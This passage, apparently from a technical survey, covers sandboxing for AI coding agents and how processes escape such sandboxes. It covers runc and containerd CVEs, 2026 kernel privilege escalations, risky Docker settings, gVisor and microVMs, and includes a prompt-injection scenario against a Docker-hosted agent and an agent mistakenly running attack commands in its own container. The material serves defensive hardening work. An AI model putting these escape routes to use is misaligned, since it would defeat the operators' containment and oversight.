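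Neither company's sandbox documentation describes a limit on disk space, memory or the number of processes. A runaway command can therefore still fill the developer's disk through the project directory. The boundary also covers only part of Claude Code. Its file tools, hooks and local tool servers run outside the sandbox, where the user's permission rules apply to the tools but not to the servers and hooks, which have the user's full access. A command that fails in the sandbox may also run again outside it, subject to the user's approval settings, unless the user turns this off. (Anthropic uses stronger isolation elsewhere. Willison lists gVisor for Claude.ai and a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork.)

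Bubblewrap needs unprivileged user namespaces, which some systems restrict. On Ubuntu 24.04, OpenAI's *Sandbox* tells users to load an extra AppArmor profile that permits them for `bwrap`. If the sandbox can't start, Codex shows a warning. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Even then, if a required program is missing, commands run without a sandbox by default. Anyone who relies on the sandbox for security should turn on `failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit instead.

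To stop an agent from creating a protected file that doesn't exist yet, Claude Code's sandbox puts an empty read-only file in its place while the command runs. If `SIGKILL` ends the session before the sandbox removes these files, later attempts to save settings at those paths fail.

### Sandlock, without a mount namespace

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a program that restricts a process with Landlock and seccomp alone, without root or cgroups. It doesn't use any namespaces, so it avoids the dependence on user namespaces. The child forks and then waits, much as in the sequence above, while the supervisor attaches itself to the seccomp filter. Landlock enforces fixed rules, such as which directories the agent may write to. The filter rejects some system calls outright and sends others to the supervisor, which decides them one at a time.

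Suppose the policy allows connections only to `pypi.org`. Sandlock looks up the address once, at the start. When the agent calls `connect`, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the requested address from the agent's memory, checks it, duplicates the agent's socket and makes the connection itself. Since the kernel never reads the agent's memory again, another thread can't switch the address after the check. This is the safe but laborious option that the Syd developer described for `clone3`.

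Sandlock can capture file changes in the same way, by redirecting writes to a separate directory that the user can later keep or discard. The BranchFS filesystem is an alternative that can also limit the total size, returning `ENOSPC` when full.

The sandbox added about 5 ms to startup time, based on the median of 20 runs of `/bin/echo` on a workstation with a six-core Ryzen 5 processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. The complete run took about 6 ms, and Docker took about 44 times as long. The Redis database ran at almost the same speed with and without the sandbox. The median round trip for small network messages rose from 20 to 55 microseconds when they went through the supervisor, which hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply.

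Sandlock's resource limits are its weak part. The supervisor counts only the memory that a program requests through certain system calls, so it doesn't count some memory growth that bypasses them. Wang and Zheng say that cgroups are stronger against a program that deliberately exhausts memory, and their threat model excludes kernel vulnerabilities and deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources. Their ten tests of permitted and forbidden actions all gave the expected result, but none was an attempt to break the rules. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and refuses to run on an older kernel instead of silently weakening its rules.

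### Startup time and missing pieces

These startup figures all come from the systems' developers, and they measure different things. Wang and Zheng's 5 ms is for one small program with no files to prepare. They also list about 30 ms for bubblewrap, but they describe testing only Docker, Sandlock and an unconfined process. MiniSandbox's 20 seconds includes unpacking a repository and a Python environment while 127 other sandboxes do the same. Its isolation step took roughly 8 seconds in one test, about a third of the preparation time, although it mostly makes system calls that take milliseconds on an idle machine.

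Sandman shows the same effect at a larger scale. Creating a single pod took a median of 2.2 seconds, or 3.7 with its network rules. In a burst of 10,000 requests, half the pods were ready after 116 seconds and all of them after 308. The choice of isolation mechanism determines most of the wait for a developer running one command at a time, but files and contention matter more for a training system, so leaving out a PID namespace or a seccomp filter there to save time is probably not worthwhile.

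The table shows what each design's own documentation describes. A dash means that it describes no such feature.

| | SWE-MiniSandbox | Codex | Claude Code | Sandlock | Sandman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User namespace | – | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| PID namespace | – | Yes | Yes | No; Landlock limits signals | Yes |
| Mount namespace | Yes, with `chroot` | Yes | Yes | No; Landlock limits access | Yes |
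| Network namespace | – | Yes, when access is off | Yes, with a proxy | No; supervisor checks connections | Yes, with firewall rules |
| Cgroup limits | No | – | – | No; supervisor counts | Processor and memory |
| Disk limit | – | – | – | Optional, with BranchFS | – |
| Seccomp filter | – | Yes | Optional | Yes | No |
| Main threat left open | Hostile code in general | Reading host files; filling the disk | Reading credentials; tools outside the sandbox | Deliberate exhaustion of resources | A hostile neighbor on the shared kernel |

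None of the five designs mentions XFS project quotas, so none documents how to combine them with PID, mount and network namespaces. Other agent sandboxes may use all of these features, but a builder can't copy the full set from any of these five. Disk limits are the feature most often missing, even though a quota adds only two commands to the setup on a host that already has a suitable XFS disk.

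## How have faults in sandbox-building software let processes out?

A process can escape from a sandbox even when every kernel feature works correctly, because the supervisor that builds the sandbox can have bugs. The supervisor has privileges on the host, but it has to open, mount and write to files in a tree that an attacker may partly control. It does some of this work after joining the sandbox's namespaces, when it is still running a program file from the host and may have host files open.

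The security notices for runc, the container runtime underneath Docker, containerd and Kubernetes, document many such mistakes. An attacker can interfere with runc when it builds a container from a hostile image (a packaged filesystem), or when `runc exec` starts another command in a running container. An agent's supervisor may use `runc exec` for every command, and a process left over from one command can prepare to interfere when runc starts the next.

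### Overwriting the host's copy of runc

In February 2019, Sarai (2019) announced in *CVE-2019-5736* that a hostile container could overwrite the host's runc program and so run code on the host as root. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski had found the flaw.

runc's design relied on the mount namespace to keep the program out of reach, since no mount in the container leads to it. But when runc enters a container, it becomes a process there. For every process, as Ubuntu explains, the kernel provides a link in `/proc` to the program file that the process is running. The link leads straight to that file, whatever mounts the namespace contains. This is how the kernel is meant to work, because a mount namespace controls which files a path can reach and doesn't take away files that a process is already using.

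The attacker needed root in the container. They also needed to have either written the image or had write access to a container that an administrator later entered with `docker exec`. The attack worked whichever command the administrator ran.

After the fix, runc copies its own program and runs the copy, so the link no longer leads to the original. LXC and Apache Mesos, two other container systems, had similar flaws. The container tool systemd-nspawn apparently did not, because it attaches to containers differently.

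### A leaked descriptor and the working directory

Rory McNamara of the security company Snyk reported CVE-2024-21626, in which runc left a file descriptor for the host's `/sys/fs/cgroup` directory open while it set up the container. runc marked the descriptor to close when the container's program started, but Sarai (2024), in *runc*, explains that this was too late because runc sets the program's working directory before that point. An attacker could make the path to the working directory lead through the open descriptor. The working directory then remained on the host after the descriptor closed, and the program could reach the rest of the host's files from there.

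According to OSV's *GHSA-xr7r-f8xq-vfvv* (2024), a copy of runc's advisory, runc's developers wrongly assumed that a process could not change to a directory outside the container after `pivot_root`. The kernel again behaved as specified. `pivot_root` replaces the root of the file tree but doesn't close file descriptors, and starting a new program doesn't change the working directory.

An attacker could exploit the flaw through a hostile image whose working directory was a symbolic link, or through a process already in the container that knew which directory the next `runc exec` would use. The advisory scores the image attacks higher, at up to 8.6 out of 10, but describes the `runc exec` attacks as arguably more dangerous in practice because nobody has to start a malicious image. The `runc exec` attacks also suit coding agents, because a supervisor usually starts each command in the project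 directory and the agent knows its path.

runc 1.1.12 made four changes:

- After changing to the working directory, runc checks that it is inside the container.
- runc closes all its internal descriptors just before it starts the container's program.
- The developers fixed the specific leaks.
- runc marks everything except standard input, output and errors to close automatically before it starts the part of itself that enters the container.

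The working-directory check is valuable because it stops the basic attack even if a later version leaks another descriptor. At the time, the runtimes crun and youki, as well as LXC, lacked this check. youki leaked a descriptor for a host directory, but the directory happened to be the container's own root. The advisory calls it "pure luck" that youki avoided the flaw.

In the sandbox from the previous section, `close_range` runs before `sandbox-init` starts, so a later change of directory to `/workspace` can't go through a leaked descriptor. If the supervisor adds a command with `setns`, it should also close the descriptors first, then change directory and check the result.

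### Mounts and writes redirected during setup

In November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three related flaws. In each, runc used a path in the container without making sure that it led to the expected file, so a second container that shared some of the same mounts could replace part of the path at the right moment. An attacker needed to start containers with custom mounts to exploit these races, and could do so with a hostile Dockerfile, the recipe from which Docker builds an image. A service that builds images from Dockerfiles written by agents was therefore at risk.

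By this stage of the setup, runc had already called `pivot_root`, so an attacker couldn't use the flaws to mount the host's ordinary files but could still reach the machine-wide files in `/proc`. One of these specifies the program that the kernel runs when a process crashes. The kernel runs that program as root on the host, outside the container's namespaces, so a container that can change this setting can take over the host.

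**CVE-2025-31133** was a fault in how runc masked files. runc mounted the container's own `/dev/null` over them without checking that it was the real null device. If an attacker replaced it with a symbolic link, runc mounted the link's target instead and left it writable. The kernel had correctly mounted the file that the path led to.

While working on a fix, the developer Li Fubang found that deleting `/dev/null` also defeated the masking. GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025) explains that runc ignored "no such file" errors because a configuration may list paths that don't exist on every machine. So if `/dev/null` was missing, runc left the sensitive files uncovered without a warning. That exposed information but didn't allow the same escape. runc now verifies the device and ignores the error only if the file to be covered doesn't exist.

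**CVE-2025-52565** affected containers with a console. runc binds a terminal from `/dev/pts` to `/dev/console`, and it assumed that nobody had replaced the terminal with a link. If an attacker had, the kernel followed the link and mounted its target instead. According to OSV's *GHSA-qw9x-cqr3-wc7r* (2025), runc made this mount before it masked sensitive paths or made them read-only, so the attacker could get a writable copy of a file that runc was about to protect.

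In 2017, Sarai added a way for programs to open the terminal through a descriptor, without a path. LXC adopted it almost immediately, but runc's developers thought it impractical because runc doesn't keep a monitoring process running beside each container. While fixing this flaw, they found a way to use Sarai's method.

**CVE-2025-52881** let attackers redirect runc's writes instead of its mounts. During setup, runc writes to files in `/proc` to set kernel parameters and to apply restrictions from AppArmor or SELinux, a similar kernel feature that uses labels. If an attacker redirected the write that applies these restrictions to a harmless file, the container's program started without them. Redirecting a write to a dangerous file could do more damage. OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025) gives the example of runc writing `docker-default`, the name of Docker's AppArmor profile, to `/proc/sysrq-trigger`,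 which crashes the host.

After a similar flaw in 2019, runc began checking that the target was a real file in `/proc`, but not that it was the right one. The kernel correctly wrote to the file that runc had opened. The maintainers knew about this weakness and were working on a broader fix when other developers reported it. runc now opens these files in a way that prevents redirection, and the maintainers checked runc's other writes for the same mistake.

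### What user namespaces and security labels stopped

The advisories give different answers for each flaw:

| Flaw | User namespace, host root not mapped | AppArmor, default profile | SELinux |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | Blocks it | Doesn't block it | Depends on the package that installs the runtime |
| CVE-2024-21626 | Reduces the harm | Not assessed separately | Reduces the harm |
| CVE-2025-31133 | Blocks the worst effects | Blocks the writes, unless the attacker also uses CVE-2025-52881 | Doesn't help |
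| CVE-2025-52565 | Blocks the worst effects | Doesn't help | Blocks the writes, unless the attacker also uses CVE-2025-52881 |
| CVE-2025-52881 | Not listed as a mitigation | Little or no protection | Little or no protection |

User namespaces protect well against several of these flaws because the host's root user owns the runc program and the dangerous settings in `/proc`, and ordinary file permissions still apply after an escape. An attacker using CVE-2024-21626 would still reach the host's file tree and could read anything open to all users.

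The protection is also incomplete when the supervisor makes the mount. For example, a file may be readable by everyone but sit in a directory that only its owner can enter. An ordinary user can't reach the file, but if an attacker tricks a privileged runc into mounting it in the container, processes there can read it without going through the directory.

In CVE-2025-52881, runc itself makes the harmful write. A user namespace limits the program in the container, not runc, which is probably why the advisory doesn't list user namespaces as a mitigation. It recommends rootless containers, in which runc runs as an ordinary user and can't write to the targeted files.

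LXC's developers consider any container without a user namespace insecure by design and don't treat escapes from one as security bugs. runc's maintainers do fix such escapes, but they strongly recommend that everyone use user namespaces. They see little reason not to, now that ID-mapped mounts have solved most of the problems with file ownership.

### Defences for a supervisor

The fixes suggest that a supervisor should close descriptors by default, so that they cross the sandbox boundary only by deliberate choice. The 2024 flaw showed that it also has to close them before it uses any path that the sandbox can influence.

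Checking a path and then using it is unsafe because another process can change the path in between. The supervisor should open the file once, check the resulting descriptor and do all further work through it. For example, this code covers a sensitive file with the null device. `dev_fd` is a descriptor for the sandbox's `/dev`, and `target_fd` is one for the file to cover, which the supervisor has already opened and checked:

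```c
int fd = openat(dev_fd, "null", O_PATH | O_NOFOLLOW | O_CLOEXEC);
struct stat st;

if (fd == -1 || fstat(fd, &st) == -1)
    err(1, "null device");              /* missing: stop, don't skip */
if (!S_ISCHR(st.st_mode) || st.st_rdev != makedev(1, 3))
    errx(1, "not the null device");     /* a link or another file */

int cover = open_tree(fd, "", AT_EMPTY_PATH | OPEN_TREE_CLONE
                              | OPEN_TREE_CLOEXEC);
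if (cover == -1 ||
    move_mount(cover, "", target_fd, "", MOVE_MOUNT_F_EMPTY_PATH

| MOVE_MOUNT_T_EMPTY_PATH) == -1)
    err(1, "cover");
```

Linux identifies the null device by major number 1 and minor number 3, which a regular file or a link can't have. Replacing `/dev/null` after the check has no effect because the mount uses the file descriptor.

Safe path resolution can itself cause failures. If another process renames or mounts something while `openat2` is following `..` within a restricted tree, the kernel may return `EAGAIN`, which means "try again". The first version of runc's 2025 fix gave up after 32 tries and reported a possible attack. In a harsh test on a 16-core laptop, Sarai estimated that about 3% of operations failed this way. The released version retries more often and allows more time, and he couldn't reproduce the error in over 50,000 tests.

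A supervisor can also avoid re-entering the sandbox after setup by sending each command through a pipe to `sandbox-init`, which starts the command from inside. The agent might interfere with `sandbox-init`, but it would gain no host files or host privileges because that program has none. The supervisor still has to treat replies from `sandbox-init` as untrusted data.

### Runtime flaws in 2026

Runtimes were still following hostile symbolic links in 2026. In June, *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) described an image in which `/dev` itself was a link. Because runc assumed that `/dev` was a directory inside the container, it could follow the link while setting up the standard devices and create a few fixed links in a host directory, or delete a file there named `ptmx`.

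The attacker couldn't choose the names or targets of the new links, or reach the important system files named `ptmx`, so the notice scores the flaw at only 3.3 out of 10. If the container uses a user namespace, the damage is mostly limited to directories that anyone can write to. Docker was unaffected because it puts a read-only layer with its own `/dev` on top of the image, which Podman and containerd don't do. The fix makes runc set up `/dev` through file descriptors.

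crun had a similar flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-47766* (2026) traces to opening `/dev` without refusing symbolic links. Version 1.28 fixes it. Debian's *CVE-2026-47766* rates the issue as minor and lists the packages in two stable releases as still vulnerable. The `set_up_files` example mounts onto `dev` by name too, so it needs the same precaution if an agent can supply the image or the writable layer survives from an earlier run.

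A more serious case involved checkpoints, which are saved copies of running containers. When containerd restored one, it did not check that `container.log` was an ordinary file. A symbolic link in its place could make a request for the container's logs return any file on the host, according to Docker's *CVE-2026-53489*. Copying an agent's results without checking for links is the same mistake. containerd fixed the flaw in versions 2.3.2, 2.2.5 and 2.1.9. Updating may not remove configuration smuggled in through another flaw in the same notice, so users may also have to recreate containers restored from untrusted checkpoints, according to Openwall (2026).

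Several people found the log flaw, including a Google security team using Gemini and Anthropic researchers working with Claude. At least four people reported the runc flaw. If researchers keep finding the same bugs independently, attackers can probably find them too, so operators should install runtime updates quickly.

Virtual machines don't remove this problem, because they also depend on helper programs on the host. Kata Containers runs containers in virtual machines and can use the virtiofsd program to share host files with them. OpenNET's *Уязвимость в Kata Containers, позволяющая обойти изоляцию контейнера* (Russian for "Vulnerability in Kata Containers that allows bypassing container isolation") describes a flaw that let a root user in a container make virtiofsd create a symbolic link on the host with root privileges, which could lead to code running as root on the host. Kata Containers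 3.31.0 fixes the flaw, CVE-2026-47243.

These 2026 flaws, none of which came from a leaked descriptor, more closely resemble the 2025 cases and a May 2021 flaw listed in runc's advisories. The 2021 flaw let an attacker cause a mount outside the container's tree by swapping the mount's destination.

### Settings that remove the boundary

An agent doesn't need a software flaw if someone has configured the sandbox to give it access. These Docker settings do so:

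| Setting | Docker option | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Docker's control socket | `-v /var/run/docker.sock:/var/run/docker.sock` | It can ask Docker to start a container with any host directory mounted |
| Privileged container | `--privileged` | All capabilities and the host's devices, without masked paths or the default seccomp filter |
| Host PID namespace | `--pid=host` | It can see every host process, and its user ID and capabilities decide what it can do to them |
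| Host network namespace | `--network=host` | It can reach the host's interfaces, loopback services and abstract sockets |

People often choose these options because an agent that builds container images needs something like Docker, and the control socket is the quickest way to provide it.

Administrators can add plugins that approve or refuse requests to Docker, but this is a fragile defence. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes CVE-2026-34040, in which Docker could drop the contents of an oversized request before passing it to a plugin. Some plugins then approved requests whose contents they had not received. The bug came from the fix for a similar problem in 2024. Hackaday warns that an attacker could use hostile text to make an AI agent in Docker exploit the bug. It is safer to give the agent a separate rootless engine, or a service that only builds images.

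Privileged containers can also reach parts of the kernel that ordinary ones can't. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* notes that many of them have `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, the capability an attacker needed to exploit one kernel flaw that developers patched in July 2026. If a program needs a single capability or device, the supervisor should grant only that one.

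Sometimes a tool mounts host directories into a container without the user noticing. After the 2025 runc fixes, some rootless containers failed with permission errors, and Sarai traced one case to a developer tool that mounted the host's whole `/dev` into the container. The tool only needed to configure terminals, and a separate `devpts` mount is a safer way to do that.

The entries in `/proc/<pid>/ns` show a shared PID or network namespace, but a control socket is harder to find. A socket mounted on its own has its own line in `/proc/<pid>/mountinfo`, but mounting all of `/run` also exposes the socket and lists only the directory.

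## What happens when the shared kernel has a bug?

Even a sandbox without any of these faults relies on the kernel's record of each process, which includes the process's user ID, capabilities and references to its namespaces. If a bug in a system call lets the caller write to the wrong place in kernel memory, an attacker may be able to change that record, become the host's root user and enter the host's mount namespace without passing a permission check. User ID maps, quota limits and Landlock rules are also in kernel memory, so they can't prevent this.

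Two older flaws show how this happens. CVE-2022-0185 was in the code that reads the options for a new mount, where a faulty length check let the caller write past the end of a buffer. CVE-2024-1086 was in nf_tables, the part of the kernel that applies firewall rules. It accepted a value it should have rejected, which caused it to free the same memory twice. The mount code required `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` and the firewall code required `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, but any user who could create a user namespace could get both capabilities inside it. Kernel developers fixed each flaw by correcting the check.

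### Six kernel flaws from 2026

Each of these flaws let an ordinary user become root on the host:

| Flaw | Faulty part of the kernel | What an attacker needed | Fix in the main kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-23111 | nf_tables | `CAP_NET_ADMIN` over any network namespace | 5 February |
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | Interface to the kernel's encryption functions | An ordinary account | 1 April |
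| GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) | Futexes, the locks that threads use to wait for each other | An ordinary account | April |
| Dirty Frag | IPsec and RxRPC, two network protocols | A new user namespace for IPsec; the RxRPC module for the other | After disclosure in May |
| Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) | Network buffers that IPsec uses | An ordinary account | By 23 May |
| CVE-2026-80521 | Cleanup of Unix sockets | A process in a standard container | 6 August |

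The nf_tables flaw came from a single exclamation mark, which reverses a condition in the C language. According to Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* (Czech for "A bug in nf_tables caused by one exclamation mark makes it possible to gain root"), when the kernel undid a failed batch of changes, it skipped the entries it should have restored. Developers fixed the bug by changing one line. In June, the company Exodus Intelligence published a full description and a working exploit that could also escape from a container.

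The GhostLock bug had been in the kernel since 2011. A helper function cleared a pointer for the wrong task, leaving the kernel with a reference to memory it had already reused. ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw* reports that the exploit works from inside containers and, according to Nebula Security, which found the flaw, succeeds 97% of the time.

In CVE-2026-80521, the kernel also used memory after freeing it. *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that a process could reach the faulty code through ordinary operations available in standard containers. Whittaker found no confirmed attacks outside research.

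In *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, Stanescu (2026) considered a container escape possible but knew of no public example. A few days later, an author at Red Hat (2026) tested the flaw from a container on the company's OpenShift platform, found it exploitable, and concluded that the platform's default controls probably wouldn't stop it. His post also promotes two Red Hat security products, but its warning about the defaults reflects poorly on Red Hat's own platform.

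The security company Depthfirst goes further and claims that containers are no longer a security boundary. Cybernews reports the company's count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. That number exaggerates the danger, because the kernel's developers assign a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, and most of these bugs don't lead to a container escape. The flaws in the table are better evidence for the claim.

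Researchers also now use AI to examine code that people had neglected. A system from the company XBOW found a flaw in networking code originally written for IBM mainframes. Few people had studied this code because it couldn't run on ordinary computers until a kernel change made it reachable there.

### Cached files that all sandboxes share

Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia let a process change the kernel's cached copy of a file that it was only allowed to read, so an attacker doesn't need to change the kernel's process records. When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps the data in memory in the page cache, which doesn't belong to any namespace, and gives later readers the same copy.

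In the example sandbox, every job uses the image in `/srv/image`, and the host shares its own programs through `/opt/tools`. If an agent altered the cached copy of a program from either directory, other sandboxes or the host could run the altered version. A read-only mount can't prevent this because it blocks requests to write to a file, and the agent doesn't make one.

The Fragnesia bug caused the kernel to lose a marker that protects cached files when it decrypts network data. The kernel can save time by decrypting the data in the memory where it arrived, but that memory may also hold part of a cached file. The marker, which is set on the network buffer, makes the kernel copy the data first. According to the kernel's own description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026), the marker could disappear when the kernel merged two buffers. The decryption code then changed the cached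 file. The fix keeps the marker when the buffers merge.

The fix for Dirty Frag itself contained a flaw, and an exploit for it became public before any patch existed, according to Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public*. The company TuxCare used the exploit to become root on several versions of AlmaLinux, Debian and Ubuntu.

### The delay between a fix and an update

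A fix in the main kernel doesn't protect a host until its Linux distribution releases an updated kernel and someone restarts the machine. Meanwhile, an attacker can study the published fix to find the flaw.

The main kernel had a fix for Copy Fail four weeks before researchers disclosed the flaw on 29 April. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, reported that no distribution had released a fixed kernel at the time of disclosure. It advised administrators to protect Kubernetes machines and automated build servers first, because these often run untrusted code. Red Hat learned of the flaw on 22 April and rated it moderate, according to the timeline in its *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026). It sped up its work on 29 April, when an exploit appeared, and released its first fix on 4 May. By then, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had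 added Copy Fail to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers were already using.

The Unix socket flaw took longer to patch. Ubuntu still listed its main kernels as vulnerable on 23 September, 48 days after the upstream fix and a day after Depthfirst published an exploit.

Administrators can sometimes disable the faulty code while they wait for a fix. Ubuntu blocked the module behind Copy Fail, but Red Hat builds the same code into its kernel, so its customers had to change a boot setting instead. The futex code behind GhostLock can't be switched off this way because ordinary programs depend on it.

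Restarting a host ends every sandbox on it, but agent sandboxes are usually short-lived. In Huang and colleagues' sample of containers from DeepSeek's platform, half lasted less than 17.4 minutes, although the longest 1% lasted more than three hours. An operator can therefore stop placing new sandboxes on a host, let most existing ones finish, and restart the host the same day.

### The dispute over user namespaces

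User namespaces keep a sandbox's root user from being root on the host, which blocked the worst effects of several runc flaws. They also let programs such as bubblewrap build sandboxes without root. But a process in a new user namespace gets capabilities that let it reach kernel code normally reserved for administrators, and developers often wrote that code assuming its callers were trustworthy.

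Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-71066* (2026) documents a typical case, a flaw in the code that schedules network traffic. Two operations could run at the same time, and one could free memory that the other was still using. An ordinary user could trigger the bug only if they were able to create a user namespace and a network namespace.

Ubuntu restricts unprivileged user namespaces with AppArmor, which lets administrators allow them for particular programs. According to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026), this restriction stopped the IPsec part of the Dirty Frag attack. But the RxRPC part didn't need a namespace, and Ubuntu loaded the RxRPC module by default, although most distributions didn't include it. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim combined the two parts so that each worked where the other failed.

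In March 2025, the security company Qualys reported three ways around the restriction, which relied on programs that Ubuntu still allowed to create user namespaces. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, replied that these were limitations of an extra layer of defense rather than vulnerabilities in their own right, and recommended stricter settings.

Much of the dispute goes away if the supervisor puts the agent in a user namespace and then stops it from creating another. In the sandbox described earlier, the agent's shell starts without `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` or `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, and a seccomp filter blocks it from creating new namespaces. The agent gets the protection of a user namespace but can't use one to reach the firewall or traffic-scheduling code.

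This only partly settles the matter on a developer's own machine, where bubblewrap runs as an ordinary user and the host has to let it create user namespaces. On Ubuntu 24.04, OpenAI recommends an AppArmor profile that allows this for bubblewrap alone, which exposes less than lifting the restriction for every program. Restricting user namespaces would have helped with at most three of the six flaws in the table: the one in nf_tables, part of Dirty Frag and probably Fragnesia. An agent could reach the other three without creating a namespace.

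### Crashes without an attacker

An agent can also trigger a kernel bug by accident and end every sandbox on the host. In the DeepSeek crash described earlier, the agent ran `grep`, an ordinary search tool, and triggered the bug when `grep` read `/proc/kpagecgroup`, a file that shows which cgroup each page of memory belongs to.

Simple precautions might have prevented this crash. The kernel normally allows only the host's root to read that file, so a sandbox with its own user namespace would probably have received a permission error. Mounting `/proc` with `subset=pid` would have left the file out. The containerd list of masked files shown earlier doesn't include it. Hiding dangerous files one at a time works only if someone knows about each of them in advance.

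Huang and colleagues describe a similar crash during a security exercise. The agent was supposed to send its attack commands to a separate virtual machine, but it ran them in its own container and crashed the kernel it was using. They warn that their access controls don't offer a general defense against kernel bugs.

### Three ways to expose less of the kernel

A builder can reduce the amount of host kernel code that an agent reaches, but each method has a cost:

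| Method | What handles the agent's system calls | Host kernel code still exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filter | The host's kernel | The code behind every permitted call | Programs that need a refused call fail |
| gVisor | An ordinary process on the host | The code behind the calls that this process makes | Some programs don't work correctly |
| MicroVM | The microVM's own kernel | The code that runs virtual machines and their devices | More memory and slower startup |

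A seccomp filter is the easiest of the three to add. It can refuse other types of socket the same way it refuses virtual-machine sockets. Programs reach the code behind Copy Fail through an encryption socket, so a filter that permits only ordinary internet and Unix sockets should block that flaw. The same rule should block the RxRPC part of Dirty Frag. Few agents need encryption or RxRPC sockets.

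Blocking `io_uring` also removes a large source of bugs. Google pays researchers for working attacks on the Linux kernel, and in 2023 it reported that 60% of submissions had used `io_uring`. It then disabled or restricted the interface in several of its products.

A filter is less useful when the bug is in something that ordinary programs need. Blocking all futex calls would break nearly every program with threads. A filter could block just the rare futex operations involved in GhostLock and allow the rest, because the operation's number is in a register, which the filter can read. But the filter's author would first have to know which operations were dangerous. Refusing Unix sockets would have blocked CVE-2026-80521 but would break many local services.

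### gVisor and the limits of imitation

gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, explain that this kernel, called the Sentry, is a single unprivileged process on the host. It intercepts the sandbox's system calls and carries them out itself, with its own versions of Linux's process management, memory management, filesystems and networking.

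For example, when the agent's shell requests its process ID, the Sentry returns it from its own records without contacting the host's kernel. When the agent requests an encryption socket, the faulty host code behind Copy Fail runs only if the Sentry makes the same request to the host. An agent that exploited a bug in the Sentry would control an unprivileged process and still need another bug to become root on the host.

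gVisor needs neither root nor hardware support for virtual machines, so it works on shared computers where users can't install a virtual machine monitor. Keeping the sandbox's state in one process has other benefits too. The system that Guo and colleagues built on gVisor can copy a whole running sandbox, including its memory and open files. In one test with circuit-design software, it took 1.03 seconds to clone an environment, compared with 86.5 seconds for the usual method of saving the program's state and loading it again.

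The Sentry has to reproduce Linux accurately enough to run programs that were never written for it, which is difficult. The Reflection Team's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection at first used gVisor as the only isolation for its training sandboxes. As the tasks became more complicated, including some that ran several containers with Docker Compose, a growing number encountered missing Linux features or subtle differences in behavior. Some of the affected tasks came from outside benchmarks that the company considered important.

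Reflection moved these tasks to Kata Containers, which gives each sandbox a small virtual machine with a real Linux kernel, and kept gVisor for the rest. Kata Containers was nearly a drop-in replacement because it works with the same container software. The report gives compatibility as the reason for the move and doesn't describe any security failure in gVisor. Compatibility matters in training because a sandbox fault could make a model fail a task.

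### DeepSeek's containers and microVMs

DeepSeek's platform, DSec, offers four types of sandbox, and the caller chooses one for each task:

| Type | Typical use | Kernel that handles the agent's calls |
|---|---|---|
| Function call | Short jobs such as compiling code | That of a virtual machine shared with other jobs |
| Container | Programming and general use of tools | That of a virtual machine shared with other containers |
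| MicroVM | Security tasks and control of a desktop | Its own |
| Full virtual machine | Android, other complete systems and graphics | Its own |

DeepSeek's platform runs many containers inside a larger virtual machine, so a kernel bug that an agent triggers in a container first affects the virtual machine's kernel. If that kernel crashes, all the containers in the virtual machine stop. An attacker who takes control of the kernel can interfere with all of them, but would also have to escape from the virtual machine to reach the physical host.

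This arrangement avoids the overhead of one kernel per sandbox, but a single kernel crash can end every container in a virtual machine. Huang and colleagues also separate users to limit the effects of kernel faults, which means fewer sandboxes fit on each machine.

One unit of the platform has nearly 160 machines, with about 30,000 processor cores and 250 TB of memory in total. It creates about 3 million sandboxes a day and has exceeded 5,000 per second. A single machine has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. If the memory is spread evenly across machines, that leaves about 0.5 GB for each container or 2 GB for each microVM. This fourfold difference doesn't measure the overhead of isolation alone, because the two types run different tasks and neither number is a hard limit. In a one-day sample from one machine, the peaks were 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs, only a twofold difference.

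A microVM wastes memory in two main ways. When it reads a file from its virtual disk, the host may cache the data once and the microVM's kernel may cache it again. A hundred microVMs reading the same file can therefore leave up to 101 copies in memory. The microVM's kernel also keeps memory that its programs have released, which the host could use for other sandboxes.

DeepSeek reduces the duplication by letting microVMs read shared images directly from the host's cache. In a test with a real training workload, this lowered peak memory use by 40.2% but raised peak processor use from 26.5% to 41.4%. Each microVM also needs extra memory equal to 1/64 of its virtual disk's size, so a 128 GB disk needs 2 GB. DeepSeek uses this method only for the read-only layers.

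DeepSeek's microVMs recover unused memory by discarding cached data that programs haven't used for a while and reporting the free memory to the host. In the same test, this reduced memory use over the whole run by 21.2% but hardly changed the peak.

MicroVMs are also harder to move to rented machines. DeepSeek sends some of its container tasks to cloud virtual machines when its own machines are more than 80% busy. Containers run there as usual, but a microVM inside a virtual machine normally needs nested virtualization, which many providers don't offer.

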